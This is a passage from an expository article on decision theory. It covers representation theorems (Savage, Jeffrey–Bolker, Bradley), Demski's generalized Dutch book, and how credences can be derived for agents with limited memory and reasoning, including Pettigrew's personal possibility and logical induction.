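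Hájek took the new numbers to be a real rival to probabilities, since they break the probability laws. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* argues that they represent the same beliefs in a different notation. We could similarly record a rod's length in metres, L, as 10 to the power L. The numbers for two rods laid end to end would then multiply instead of adding, but the rods would be the same. On this account, two descriptions are equivalent if we can translate the credences and the utilities separately, number by number. Zynda's description meets this condition, because 0.6 always becomes 6.4 and the utilities stay the same. The homeowner's second description does not, because the same utility u becomes 3u/4 in one state and 3u/2 in the other.

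This distinction seems right. A homeowner who thinks the chance of a flood is one in two has a different opinion about the river from one who thinks it is one in three, even if they make all the same choices. If so, Zynda's example is fairly harmless, and state-dependent utility is the more serious obstacle to inferring credences from preferences.

An agent's real beliefs might not match any of these descriptions, as with Jones and his whisky. In *Rejecting Representationalism*, Meacham and Weisberg also imagine Sherlock Holmes acquiring the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but keeping his old preferences. The probabilities and utilities that Savage's theorem derives from those preferences would then no longer describe Holmes's mind.

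Christensen tried to close the gap with a norm that if you are more confident of one proposition than of another, you ought to prefer a prize that depends on the first to the same prize on the second. Someone who obeys this norm and Savage's postulates will have credences that rank propositions in the same order as Savage's probability. But Meacham and Weisberg object that many sets of numbers that aren't probabilities also give that order, so the norm supports only de Finetti's conditions on likelihood rankings. They find those conditions more plausible than Savage's postulates about preferences, which makes the postulates a poor basis for defending the conditions.

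It might be enough if only the order of credences were real, a view many philosophers have attributed to Zynda. Meacham and Weisberg reply that the sizes of the gaps between credences also affect what people do. You would decide instantly whether to stake a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 or on George W. Bush being an alien. Choosing between Bush being an alien and Dick Cheney being one would take longer, presumably because your credences in those two propositions are close.

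The theorem is also less useful to someone observing real people, who often violate the postulates. Many shoppers will drive across town to pay $40 instead of $50 for groceries but not to pay $2,285 instead of $2,295 for a computer. People's preferences might come close to maximizing expected utility, but Meacham and Weisberg point out that other theories of similar generality, such as Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory, predict human choices better.

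A preference functionalist can rule out the story about Holmes in the same way as the one about Jones. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* describes an extreme version of this reply, constructivism, which holds that credences only summarize preferences. A constructivist has to say that the homeowner's two descriptions mean the same thing, and therefore that there is no fact about whether she thinks a flood has a chance of 1/2 or 1/3.

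A more moderate functionalist can define credences by their connections to evidence as well as to choice. If the homeowner has a record showing floods in 30 of the past 90 years, and her beliefs normally follow such records, a credence of 1/3 describes her better than 1/2 does. The observer can then choose between the two descriptions, but only by knowing what evidence the agent has and how the agent responds to it, which Savage's ranking of acts doesn't include.

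## Deriving probability and utility from preferences between propositions: Jeffrey and Bolker

Savage's agent must rank acts that nobody could perform, and it has no credence about what it will do. In *The Logic of Decision* (1965), the philosopher Richard Jeffrey avoided both problems by treating acts, states and outcomes as propositions. "It rains", "the walker takes her umbrella" and "the walker gets wet" all belong to one algebra, and the agent has credences in all of them and preferences between them. The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved the representation theorem and interpreted it for Jeffrey's theory in *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability* (1967).

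### The value of a proposition

Jeffrey called the value of a proposition's being true its desirability. It is the average of the desirabilities of the different ways the proposition could be true, weighted by how likely each one is if the proposition is true. For two propositions A and B that can't both be true,

des(A or B) = [P(A) × des(A) + P(B) × des(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

To apply this to the walker, we need her credences in all four possibilities, each of which includes what she will do. Suppose she thinks she is as likely to take the umbrella as to leave it, whatever the weather.

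| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the umbrella | credence 0.3, desirability 5 | credence 0.2, desirability 5 |
| Leaves the umbrella | credence 0.3, desirability 0 | credence 0.2, desirability 10 |

Leaving the umbrella has a desirability of (0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 10)/0.5 = 4, and taking it has a desirability of 5, which match their expected utilities from before. The formula also gives desirabilities of 2.5 for rain, 7.5 for no rain, and 4.5 for the proposition that covers every possibility. Learning that a proposition is true would be good news to her if its desirability is above 4.5 and bad news if it is below.

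The weights are conditional on the act, so Jeffrey doesn't have to assume that the weather is independent of her choice. If she usually leaves the umbrella on days that turn out dry, her credences might be 0.4 and 0.1 in the top row and 0.2 and 0.3 in the bottom row. Leaving it would then have a desirability of 6. Evidential and causal decision theorists disagree about whether that gives her a reason to leave it, but both can state their rules in Jeffrey's framework.

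Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, explains that this framework doesn't need causally impossible gambles. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory and Savage's may require a gamble that gives fine weather if a coin lands heads, although a coin toss can't affect the weather. When Jeffrey's agent considers "A or B", she keeps the credences she already had in A and B, so she never has to imagine a world that works differently from her own. The mother with one treat and two children can value "Ben gets the treat after a fair toss" without having to rank an act that yields this outcome even when nobody tosses a coin.

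The framework has no ultimate consequences either. One of Savage's examples of a consequence was a refreshing swim with friends. Broome points out that the swimmer might get cramp and then might drown, so how much she wants the swim already depends on her beliefs. In Bolker's version, every proposition divides into more specific ones, so dividing them never reaches an ultimate consequence.

### Bolker's axioms

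Bolker's theorem covers any agent whose preferences meet these conditions:

- Ordering: the agent can rank any two propositions except the impossible one, which it doesn't rank at all, and its ranking is transitive.
- Averaging: if A and B can't both be true and the agent prefers A to B, then "A or B" ranks strictly between them. If it is indifferent between A and B, "A or B" is equally good.
- Impartiality: suppose A and B are incompatible and equally good, and the agent is indifferent between "A or C" and "B or C" for some C that is incompatible with both and not equally good. Then it is also indifferent between "A or D" and "B or D" for every D incompatible with both.
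- Continuity: if a growing or shrinking series of propositions closes in on A, then whatever is strictly better or worse than A is also strictly better or worse than every member of the series from some point on.
- A complete algebra without smallest elements: the algebra contains the disjunction of any collection of its propositions, even an infinite one, and every possible proposition divides into two smaller ones.

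Averaging is easy to accept. The walker doesn't know whether it will rain, so "rain or no rain" shouldn't be better than both or worse than both. The axiom is much weaker than independence because it covers only mixtures in the proportions given by the agent's own credences, while independence covers mixtures in any proportions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, averaging doesn't directly conflict with Allais's preferences. But it excludes credences of zero. If B had a credence of zero, "A or B" would be exactly as good as A, not strictly between A and B. Bolker's answer was to leave such propositions out of the algebra, which is awkward when the proposition is an act that the agent is sure it won't choose.

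Impartiality provides a test of equal likelihood. Suppose the walker has mislaid a $20 note, which may be in her coat, in her desk or gone for good. She would be equally glad to find it in either place. If she would rather hear "coat or gone" than "desk or gone", she must think the coat is the likelier place, because the first report leaves more hope of finding the note. If she is indifferent between the reports, she must think the two places equally likely. The axiom guarantees that if the test shows equal likelihood with one third proposition, such as "gone", it will do so with any other we could use. Savage's fourth postulate plays the same role for bets. Jeffrey admitted that "the axiom is there because we need it". Broome adds that we can explain why the test works only by assuming that the agent averages desirabilities by credence, which is what the theorem is supposed to prove. He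 finds Savage's postulate no better in this respect.

The condition on the algebra is structural, and it commits the agent to infinitely many beliefs. The usual defence is Savage's appeal to further coin tosses.

### How the proof finds the numbers

Bolker (1998), in *The Logic of Decision*, a talk in Jeffrey's honour, outlines the idea behind the proof. Choose a level of desirability x, and let J(x, A) be the amount by which A falls short of that level, weighted by A's credence:

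J(x, A) = P(A) × (x − des(A)).

At level 4.5, the walker's shortfall for rain is 0.6 × (4.5 − 2.5) = 1.2. For no rain it is 0.4 × (4.5 − 7.5) = −1.2, which is a surplus. The two cancel, so "rain or no rain" has a desirability of 4.5. In general, the shortfalls of incompatible propositions add up, and a proposition's desirability is the level at which its shortfall is zero.

We have to find such a function without knowing P in advance. Bolker showed that every averaging desirability function comes from some J that adds up in this way at each level and increases with the level. Without impartiality, J might rise along a curve. Impartiality holds exactly when we can choose J to rise in a straight line, and the slope for A is then the agent's credence in A.

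Bolker also called impartiality a "thin disguise for fair coins and arbitrary gambles", which qualifies Broome's contrast with Savage. Jeffrey's agent never has to rank artificial gambles, but the impartiality axiom makes its preferences as regular as they would be if it could rank them.

### One ranking, several sets of credences

Savage's theorem gives a single probability function, at least if each consequence has the same utility in every state, but Bolker's theorem usually doesn't. Suppose the walker has applied for a job, and let A be the proposition that she gets it.

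| | A | Not A |
|---|---|---|
| First description: credence | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| First description: desirability | 1 | −1 |
| Second description: credence | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Second description: desirability | 5/6 | −5/4 |
| Credence times desirability, in either description | 0.5 | −0.5 |

Both descriptions rank A above the certain proposition, which has a desirability of 0, and rank not-A below it. They also rank all more specific propositions in the same order. We get the second description from the first by multiplying the credence in each proposition X by 1 + 0.2 × des(X) and dividing its desirability by the same factor. This preserves the order of desirabilities and the averaging formula.

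Bolker's uniqueness theorem gives all the possible changes. For suitable numbers a, b, c and d, the new functions are

P′(X) = P(X) × (c × des(X) + d)

des′(X) = (a × des(X) + b) / (c × des(X) + d).

Here ad − bc must be positive, and c × des(X) + d must be positive for every proposition and equal 1 for the certain proposition. In the example, a and d are 1, b is 0 and c is 0.2. The theorem allows more changes than London and Mohseni (2025) do in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, where only the zero and unit of utility can change, with the probabilities rescaled to match.

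Any credences above zero would fit the preferences of the homeowner by the river. For the walker, once the certain proposition has a desirability of 0, the credences can vary only with the single number c. The two descriptions still give her different beliefs. In the first, she thinks she is as likely as not to get the job, and in the second, she thinks she probably will. Steele and Stefánsson (2020), in *Notes to Decision Theory*, point out that two different probability functions on an infinite algebra like Bolker's always rank at least one pair of propositions differently by likelihood.

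The remaining freedom depends on how high and how low desirabilities can go. If every way of getting the job has a desirability of 1 and every way of missing it has a desirability of −1, c can be anything between −1 and 1, and the credence in A can be anything between 0 and 1. If more specific propositions have desirabilities as high as 4 and as low as −4, c must lie between −1/4 and 1/4, and the credence in A between 0.375 and 0.625. With a range from −100 to 100, the credence lies between 0.495 and 0.505. If desirabilities have no upper or lower limit, c must be 0. The probabilities are then unique, and we can change only the zero and unit of desirability.

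It is hard to tell whether a given agent's desirabilities are unlimited. They must be unlimited in both directions, because a function that is unlimited in only one has an equivalent that stays within limits. This requires a ranking with no best or worst proposition, but such a ranking isn't enough. Broome calls Jeffrey's exact condition "intuitively opaque" and knows of no better one.

### Ways to fix the credences

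James Joyce thinks this looseness is right, because reasonable conditions on preferences shouldn't be enough to determine what someone believes. To get unique credences, we can add the agent's judgements about which propositions are more likely, along with axioms for those judgements. If the walker says that she is no more likely to get the job than to miss it, that rules out the second description. *The Qualitative Grounds of Quantitative Confidence* also obtains a unique probability function by combining a preference relation with comparative confidence. But the observer must then learn about some of the agent's beliefs from something other than its preferences.

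*A Unified Bayesian Decision Theory* (Bradley 2006) still relies only on preferences but adds conditional propositions, such as "if it rains, the trip is off". Suppose that in the first description, getting the job with a high salary has a desirability of 2, and missing it and losing her current job has a desirability of −2. On Bradley's account, the desirability of the prospect "if she gets the new job, the salary is high, and if she doesn't, she loses her current one" is the average of these two, weighted by her credences in getting and not getting the new job. That is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−2) = 0, so she should be indifferent between this prospect and the certain proposition.

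In the second description, the two desirabilities become 2/1.4 = 1.43 and −2/0.6 = −3.33. The average is 0.6 × 1.43 − 0.4 × 3.33, or about −0.48, so she should prefer the certain proposition. Her preference therefore distinguishes descriptions that agree about every unconditional proposition. It can do so because the conditional gives the high salary all of her credence in getting the job, not just the credence the salary had before. Savage's acts work the same way, and Bradley treats them as conditional prospects of this kind.

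Bradley's theorem makes probabilities unique without assuming that a consequence is equally good in every state, but it requires a rich supply of prospects. For any small set of prospects, there must be propositions that the agent considers as likely as not and that make no difference to how much it values those prospects. For any two prospects, there must be another whose desirability is the sum of theirs, though Bradley says a more limited version of this requirement would work with harder mathematics. He also sets the credence in "if A, then B" equal to the credence in B given A. David Lewis and others showed that this can't hold in general if conditionals obey both ordinary logic and the probability laws, so Bradley gives up some of the ordinary logic of conditionals.

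Both remedies keep an infinite algebra. For finite ones, the philosopher Zoltan Domotor published conditions in 1978 that are necessary and sufficient for a representation of Jeffrey's kind. They are much more complicated than averaging and impartiality, since credences and desirabilities are both unknown and the formula multiplies them. Their complexity makes them hard to defend as demands of rationality. Finite rankings also constrain credences very little. If the only possibilities are rain and no rain and someone prefers no rain, the certain proposition ranks between them, and every credence in rain strictly between 0 and 1 fits this ranking.

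### A Dutch book for preferences between propositions

Demski's *Generalizing Foundations of Decision Theory II* tries to derive Jeffrey's theory from exploitation arguments alone, without requiring the algebra to be complete or infinitely divisible.

In Demski's game, the agent holds a proposition, some money and tickets that pay if certain propositions are true, all initially chosen by the bookie. The bookie then makes a series of offers. The agent can always keep what it has, and if it is indifferent, the bookie decides. The bookie may then test propositions, which settles whether they are true, within the limits of what the agent holds, and the winning tickets pay. The bookie can stop at any point.

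Whether the agent regrets the result depends on which proposition it held when the tests began:

- If it is the one the agent started with, we compare its final position with what it would have had by refusing every offer, given the same tests and results. The agent has regret if it is no better off, and strict regret if it is worse off.
- If it is a different one, the tests might have gone differently had the agent refused. The agent then has regret only if its final position is no better than any result it could have had by refusing, and strict regret only if it is worse than all of them.

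A generalized Dutch book is a strategy for the bookie that leaves the agent with regret however the game goes, and with strict regret in at least one case.

Averaging is a good example of how the arguments work. Suppose someone prefers a weekend in Paris to one in Rome, but likes "Paris or Rome" better than either. The bookie starts her with Paris and charges her a dollar to swap it for "Paris or Rome". He then tests which of the two she gets. Either way she is a dollar poorer, and both outcomes are worse than the Paris weekend she started with. If she instead likes "Paris or Rome" less than either, he starts her with it and charges her a dollar to swap it for Rome. If she had refused, the test would have given her one of the two weekends at no charge.

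The other arguments follow the same pattern. A version of the money pump establishes transitivity. Demski defines the credence in a proposition as the value of a $1 ticket on it, and derives the probability laws using much the same trades as the ordinary Dutch book. He also shows that no possible proposition can have a credence of zero. If one did, the bookie could take a ticket on it from the agent for nothing and then run the test, and the agent would lose a dollar if the proposition were true and gain nothing if it were false. Jeffrey's averaging formula follows from one more set of tickets. Conversely, if an agent's preferences fit such credences and desirabilities, the agent can extend them to money and tickets in a way that no generalized Dutch book can exploit.

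Demski doesn't prove that probabilities and utilities must be real numbers. His arguments don't rule out someone who won't accept any chance of death for a second candy bar. On a single scale, the candy bar's value to her must be infinitesimal, meaning above zero but smaller than every positive fraction of the value of survival. Credences can be infinitesimal too. If a dart is equally likely to hit any of infinitely many points, each point needs a credence above zero, but no positive real number is small enough. Demski therefore uses the surreal numbers, which include infinite and infinitesimal numbers as well as the real ones.

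The numbers aren't unique either. The job applicant could price a $1 ticket on getting the job at 50 cents or at 60, and each price fits an extension of her preferences that the bookie can't exploit. Her original preferences don't determine the price, so the tickets settle her credence only because she has to choose one.

Demski himself is uneasy about parts of the set-up, especially the long list of assumptions about money, such as that any strict preference must be worth paying for and that enough money must overcome any preference. He also calls his definition of regret clunky. It has two cases because someone who trades "anything at all" for "Paris", and then learns that the answer is Paris, can't complain that she would have had Paris anyway. A more natural definition, on which an agent has regret if different preferences would have served it better, would leave every agent open to a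 Dutch book, because a bookie could reward irrational preferences.

The results also depend on the rules for the bookie. Demski's agent chooses based only on the current offers, so it can't follow a policy like Thornley's, which depends on offers already turned down. The argument gets completeness by also requiring the agent to choose something from every set of offers. In a related theory by the economist John Quiggin, the bookie has to keep every earlier offer open, and the money pump for transitivity no longer works. Demski's argument is still the simplest derivation of Jeffrey's formula, but it is convincing only for an agent that has reason to care about this game.

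### Beliefs about oneself and nothing impossible

*Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* (Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein, 2025) argues that Jeffrey's framework is better suited than Savage's to an agent that is part of its world. It proposes two requirements for a decision model. Richness means that the model includes every proposition the agent can consider, including those about itself. Austerity means that it includes only what the agent thinks possible.

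Savage's framework gives the agent no credences about its own acts, and it may require the agent to rank acts it considers impossible, such as one that brings nuclear war if it rains and an alien invasion if it doesn't. Jeffrey's algebra can include propositions about the agent itself, such as "I will take the umbrella" or "my credence in rain at noon will be 0.7", and it excludes anything the agent considers impossible.

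This is an advantage in what the agent can have beliefs about, but it doesn't show that the agent can manage those beliefs. As with Cox's theorem, the agent has to treat logically equivalent propositions as the same, however hard the equivalence is to see. A reply in the discussion of *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* also acknowledges that the standard framework assumes complete and consistent preferences, though other versions relax completeness. The framework represents a credence of 0.5 in "I will take the umbrella" in the same way as a credence of 0.5 in rain, and Herrmann thinks it needs additions before it can represent how an agent comes to see something as being under its control.

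London and Mohseni adapt the framework to an agent that starts with a coarse algebra and refines it. In their example, an arborist and a baker both want a rare orange and see only two options, dividing it or fighting over it. On reflection, they notice different ways to divide it, one of which gives the arborist the seeds and the baker the rind, as each wants. An agent can't list such distinctions in advance, but it can have expectations about how much they will matter. London and Mohseni require the agent's current valuation of an act to equal its expected valuation after refining the act. They prove that, under broad conditions, such an agent expects to gain by refining its options before choosing.

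Such an agent needs only finitely many propositions at a time, which removes much of the practical objection to an infinite algebra. But London and Mohseni define the coarse algebra as part of a complete and infinitely divisible one, and they assume the agent's credences and utilities; Bolker's theorem doesn't derive them from the agent's coarse ranking.

### Utility without whole worlds

Demski sees another advantage for embedded agents. His *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* argues against a view he calls reductive utility. On this view, a possible world is a complete physical description of the universe, and the utility function gives each world a number that a computer could calculate to any desired precision.

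He tests the view with an example in which you can press a button on any day. Your utility is 10 if you ever press it and −10 if you never do, and on any given day you don't mind waiting until tomorrow. We can write each world as an endless string of digits, with a 1 for the day you press the button and a 0 for every other day. A program that calculates utility can search for a 1 and print 10 if it finds one. If you never press the button, the search never ends, because no finite run of zeros rules out a later 1. So no program can compute this utility as a function of worlds, even though the preference is easy to understand.

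Jeffrey's agent only needs the desirability of propositions, so it never has to evaluate a whole world. Suppose its credence is 1/4 that it will never press the button, 3/8 that it will press it on the first day, 3/16 on the second, and so on, halving each day. The desirability of its situation is 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 10 = 5. If the first day passes without a press, a little arithmetic shows that its credence that it will ever press the button falls to 0.6 and the desirability falls to 2. After another such day, they fall to 3/7 and about −1.4. The agent would press the button at once, since doing so has a desirability of 10.

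Bolker's algebra has no whole worlds to evaluate, because every proposition can be divided into more specific ones. Demski thinks this is closer to how people reason, since they start from what they can think about, and beliefs and preferences about tables are as legitimate as those about quarks.

In a review of the essay, the AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy agrees that utility shouldn't depend on the agent's current theory of physics, because the agent would have to rebuild its preferences whenever that theory changed. But she thinks Jeffrey and Bolker offer only a hint of a solution, since they don't explain what language the propositions are in or how their desirabilities change with observation. She thinks an agent can keep a utility function and still solve the problem, and cites her own theory, infra-Bayesian physicalism, as an example, though it has limitations.

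Kosoy's reply to the button example is more damaging. Suppose someone picks a computer program at random at the beginning of time, and the button is pressed on day n if the program halts after n steps. A computer can easily calculate the probability of any sequence of presses and non-presses over a finite number of days. But the probability that the button is ever pressed is the probability that a random program halts, known as Chaitin's constant, which no program can compute. The calculation above was easy because the credences halved from day to day.

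Demski later explained that he had combined separate points, and that beliefs and utilities about events make sense whether or not anything is computable. That second claim still holds, because an agent can have preferences about the button without a rule for evaluating every possible history. But Kosoy's example shows that the agent may be unable to work out what those preferences imply.

### Finding out what an agent prefers

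Elliott accepts that Jeffrey's framework has room for credences about acts and outcomes, but he doubts that it supports the usual conclusions about belief. The theorem gives the agent a credence in every proposition in the algebra. To conclude that a rational agent's credences are probabilities, we also need to know that the algebra contains exactly the propositions the agent has credences in. An algebra of every set of possible worlds contains far more propositions than anyone has opinions about. Elliott suggests arguing that a rational agent has credences in exactly the propositions it has preferences about, but that would be a substantial further step.

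His other objection affects anyone applying the theorem to a particular agent. Savage's preferences are dispositions to choose, so an observer can at least look for them in behaviour, but Jeffrey's are closer to desires. An agent prefers A to B if it finds the prospect of A more desirable, whether or not anyone could make A true. We can watch the walker choose between taking her umbrella and leaving it, but nobody can offer her a choice between rain and no rain. Bradley's remedy increases the difficulty, since he grants that choices reveal attitudes to conditional prospects only indirectly. An observer who wants to use Bolker's theorem needs other evidence of what the agent finds desirable, such as the agent's own reports, and has to decide how far to trust it.

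## Checking for limits of memory and reasoning

Every real agent has finite memory and limited time to think, so it may have too few beliefs and preferences for a theorem to apply, or may treat one proposition as two because it hasn't had time to work out that they are the same.

### Infinitely many propositions

Savage's theorem requires an agent that can divide the states into events of arbitrarily low probability, and Bolker's requires an algebra with no smallest propositions. Cox's proof also needs infinitely many propositions if a density assumption is used to close its gap. The controller that judges which of four valves is stuck has only sixteen propositions, too few to meet any of these requirements.

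The usual remedy is to add imaginary coin tosses. An agent doesn't have to store a separate belief about every sequence of tosses, because one rule, "halve the credence for each toss", covers them all. Elliott (2017) makes a similar point about arithmetic in *A Representation Theorem for Frequently Irrational Agents*. He says he has always believed, in a dispositional sense, that 1,523,410 is one less than 1,523,411, even though he had never thought about it before.

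But the rule eventually needs more precision than a finite memory can hold. Suppose the controller rounds every credence to the nearest hundredth. It then assigns 0.01 to seven heads in a row, but 0 to eight heads in a row and to each of the other 255 sequences of eight tosses. For each sequence, it will therefore give away a ticket that pays $1 if that sequence comes up, so it will lose $1 whatever happens. Its beliefs about the valves may be coherent, and it faces this sure loss only because we added the coins.

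We can extend a finite ranking of events by likelihood to the coins without breaking Savage's postulates exactly when some probability already matches the ranking. The extension then gives each sequence of tosses its usual chance. If no probability matches, as with the bettor on five horses, every extension breaks one of the postulates. So even if we assume only that such an extension is possible, and not that the agent has beliefs about the coins, our assumption is as strong as the conclusion. The coins are a fair way to measure the credences of an agent that we already know to be probabilistic, but they don't help to show that an agent ought to be probabilistic.

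### A bet on a digit of π

De Finetti's and Joyce's arguments need only a few propositions, but like all the other derivations they require logical omniscience, or being certain of every logical truth and knowing every consequence of one's beliefs. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) illustrates the problem with the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Someone who hasn't calculated the digit has no reason to favour any of the ten candidates, so 1/10 seems a sensible credence. But the claim is either true in every possible world or false in every possible world, so the probability laws require a credence of 1 or 0.

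Suppose the walker will buy or sell a $1 ticket on the claim for 10 cents. If the digit is a 7, a bookie who has calculated it will buy the ticket from her, and she will lose 90 cents. If it isn't, he will sell her the ticket, and she will lose 10 cents. This is a Dutch book, unlike a bet with a bookie who has seen how a coin landed, because the digit couldn't have been different.

Her beliefs also fail Joyce's test. With a credence of 1/10 in each digit, her squared error is 0.9² + 9 × 0.1² = 0.9, while someone who is certain of the correct digit scores 0 in every possible world. Cox, Savage, and Jeffrey and Bolker build the same demand into their set-ups by treating sentences that are true in the same possibilities as one proposition or event. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's agent has to work out the final chances in any gamble, however many stages it has.

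An observer can test for this kind of failure by showing the agent the calculation. If the walker then changes her probability to 0 or 1, she lacked only the result, but if she keeps it at 1/10, the failure has another cause.

A computer could give her this digit, but no known method would reach the 10¹⁰⁰th. Keeping many beliefs consistent can be just as hard. A truth table for 300 unrelated sentences has 2³⁰⁰ rows, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Shortcuts often exist, but no known shortcut is fast in every case.

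### Probabilities that no program can calculate

If an agent's language includes arithmetic, even unlimited time isn't enough. Hilary Putnam wanted an inductive logic (a system that assigns probabilities to sentences) that could express scientific hypotheses and whose probabilities were accessible to us. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) prove in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* that these aims conflict.

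Mercier and colleagues begin with axioms that the logicians Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir published in 1982. The axioms give every true sentence of arithmetic probability 1 and every false one probability 0, whether or not anyone can prove which it is. Mercier and colleagues show that no formula of arithmetic defines a probability function that satisfies these axioms. Such a formula would also define truth in arithmetic, which Alfred Tarski proved no formula of arithmetic can do. Every computable function can be defined by a formula of arithmetic, so none of these probability functions is computable.

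Much of the trouble comes from one axiom, Gaifman's condition, which requires the probability that some number has a property to equal the limit, as n grows, of the probability that at least one of the first n numbers has it. Even if we require certainty only about what is provable, adding this condition still gives every true arithmetical sentence probability 1 and every false one probability 0.

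Mercier and colleagues therefore drop the condition. Their weaker axioms give probability 1 to whatever follows from Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, and apply the sum rule to sentences that are provably incompatible. Some probability functions that satisfy these axioms are computable in the limit, meaning that a program can print a series of estimates that converges on the right value, but the program never indicates how close it has come. They also prove that no program can calculate such a function to arbitrary precision or produce bounds that approach the right values from one side.

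To see why, suppose a program could calculate the probabilities. We could then use it to go through the sentences of arithmetic one by one, adding either the sentence or its negation to a list and always keeping the list's probability above zero. At least one of the two would always work, and the program would eventually find it. The finished list would settle every question in arithmetic without contradicting the axioms, and Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that no program can produce such a list.

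This result shows that no program can find a coherent table of credences for every finite set of sentences we might give it. Any particular finite set still has a coherent table, and a small program could contain that table.

### Counting only the worlds an agent hasn't ruled out

One response is to require less of the agent. A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses the agent money in every possible world, so the argument depends on which worlds count as possible. In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed counting every world that the agent's reasoning has not yet ruled out, even if some are logically impossible. Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, develops this idea and calls such worlds personally possible.

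Before the walker does the calculation, ten such worlds are open to her, one for each digit. If her credence in each digit is 1/10, no set of fair bets loses her money in all ten. The bookie who has done the calculation is then only better informed, like the one who has seen the coin. If her credence in each digit were 1/5, she would still face a Dutch book, because she would pay $2 for ten tickets knowing that only one can win.

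Pettigrew's norm, Personal Probabilism, requires credences to be a weighted average of the truth values in the open worlds. Under this norm, an agent becomes subject to the ordinary laws of probability one at a time, as she reasons. Suppose C is a long formula that is equivalent to "A or B", but she hasn't noticed. All eight combinations of true and false are open to her, so she can have any credences in A, B and C, even 0.7 in A and 0.2 in C. Once she notices the equivalence, her credence in C must be at least as high as her credence in A and in B, and no higher than their sum. If she also works out that A and B can't both be true, her credence in C must equal the sum.

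Daniel Garber proposed in 1983 that agents can learn logical facts the way they learn other facts. Astronomers knew about an anomaly in Mercury's orbit long before Einstein showed that general relativity explains it. A physicist who was already certain of the anomaly could still learn that the theory entails it. If her credence was 0.3 in the theory, 0.4 in the entailment and 0.2 in both, learning of the entailment would raise her credence in the theory to 0.2/0.4 = 0.5.

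This works only if she already has a credence in the entailment and understands what it means. Pettigrew therefore also lets agents learn by ruling out worlds directly. Suppose the agent who has noticed that C is "A or B" has credences of 3/12 in A, 8/12 in B and 9/12 in C. These credences put weights of 2/12 on the world where A and B are both true, 1/12 on A alone, 6/12 on B alone and 3/12 on neither. When she works out that A and B can't both be true, she removes the first world and rescales the rest, which gives her credences of 1/10 in A, 6/10 in B and 7/10 in C. If she planned to update in a way that no such weights could produce, a bookie could exploit her as in Lewis's Dutch book.

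In related proposals, Gaifman limits the language in which an agent reasons at any one time, and Robbie Williams extends Hacking's idea to the accuracy argument, for agents who are unsure which logic is correct.

Pettigrew argues that an agent can still be at fault for not thinking, using a theorem by the statistician I. J. Good about the value of information. Suppose someone offers the walker a ticket for $2 that pays $10 if the digit is a 7. Without calculating, she values it at $1 and refuses. If she calculates first, she has a 1/10 chance of finding that the ticket is worth buying and making $8, so the calculation is worth 80 cents to her. She is at fault if she skips it when it would have cost her less than that. By this standard, an agent that could reason instantly and without effort would be required to be logically omniscient. For any other agent, deciding whether a calculation is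 worthwhile also takes time and effort.

Another objection is that an agent might not notice that a sentence is true in all of the agent's open worlds. Pettigrew says this can't happen, because ruling out the other worlds involves realizing that the sentence is true. This is hard to accept, because someone who knows the rules of sudoku and reads the printed digits seems to have ruled out every grid but one, yet she still has to solve the puzzle. If we say she hasn't ruled out the other grids until she has solved it, we can apply the norm only if we know exactly which steps she has taken.

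### A theorem for incoherent agents

Elliott weakens the requirements much further because he wants to describe how ordinary people think, not how they should. His theorem uses only preferences between outcomes and simple gambles, which give one prize if a proposition is true and another if it is false. He first looks for a proposition that the agent considers as likely as not. If she prefers a trip to Paris to a dinner but doesn't care which she gets on heads and which on tails, her credence in heads is 1/2. Gambles on the coin then show how her utilities are spaced. Her credence in any other proposition P is given by where she values a gamble on P between the utilities of its two prizes. If the gamble gives a prize with utility 1 when P is true and 0 when it is false, and she values it at 0.75, her credence in P is 0.75.

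The theorem derives each credence from a separate set of gambles, so logical relations between propositions hardly constrain the agent's credences. In Elliott's example, the agent has a credence of 0.75 in P but 0.25 in "P or Q". The theorem still requires her credences in a proposition and its negation to sum to 1, and it gives equal credences to propositions that she believes are equivalent. Her credences are unique if she values these gambles by expected utility. The example has six propositions and nine outcomes, so the theorem doesn't need infinitely many of either, provided we don't count "A and B" and "A and B and B" as different propositions.

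Some of the axioms are still demanding. One requires us to get the same credence in P whichever prizes we use. Without it we get a range, such as 1/4 to 1/2 if one gamble gives 1/4 and another gives 1/2. Another axiom requires every gamble to be worth exactly as much as some outcome or some gamble on the coin. If the prizes have only three evenly spaced utilities, the axiom can hold only if the agent's credences are multiples of 1/4. If the agent's credence is 0.6, a weaker version of the axiom lets us infer only that it is between 1/2 and 3/4.

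The agent the theorem describes can still accept bets that guarantee a loss. A bookie could sell her a $1 ticket on P for 75 cents and buy one on "P or Q" from her for 25 cents, and she would lose at least 50 cents. The theorem also doesn't cover gambles with three or more prizes, and the observer has to know in advance which propositions she has credences in.

### Logical induction

Hacking's approach applies to logical relations that an agent has already worked out. Garrabrant and colleagues object that this leaves open what the agent should believe about relations that it suspects but hasn't proved. Their alternative, logical induction, describes an agent that revises its credences every day as proofs come in. It weakens the Dutch book argument by limiting the bookies:

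1. Each day, a slow but reliable process adds theorems to a list. On day n, for example, the list might contain every theorem with a proof of at most n characters.
2. The agent sets a price between $0 and $1 for each sentence. This is its credence, and the price at which it will buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if the sentence is true.
3. Computer programs called traders buy and sell these tickets. The time a trader can take to choose its strategy for day n must grow no faster than a polynomial in n, such as n³. The amounts it trades must change continuously with the prices, which ensures that there are always prices at which it doesn't want to trade.
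4. We value each trader's holdings in every world that is still open. A world here is any way of labelling sentences true or false that respects "and", "or" and "not" and makes all the theorems on the list true.

A trader exploits the agent if the trader's possible losses, across all days and all worlds not yet ruled out at the time, never exceed some fixed amount, while its possible gains have no limit. The agent is a logical inductor if no trader of this kind exploits it.

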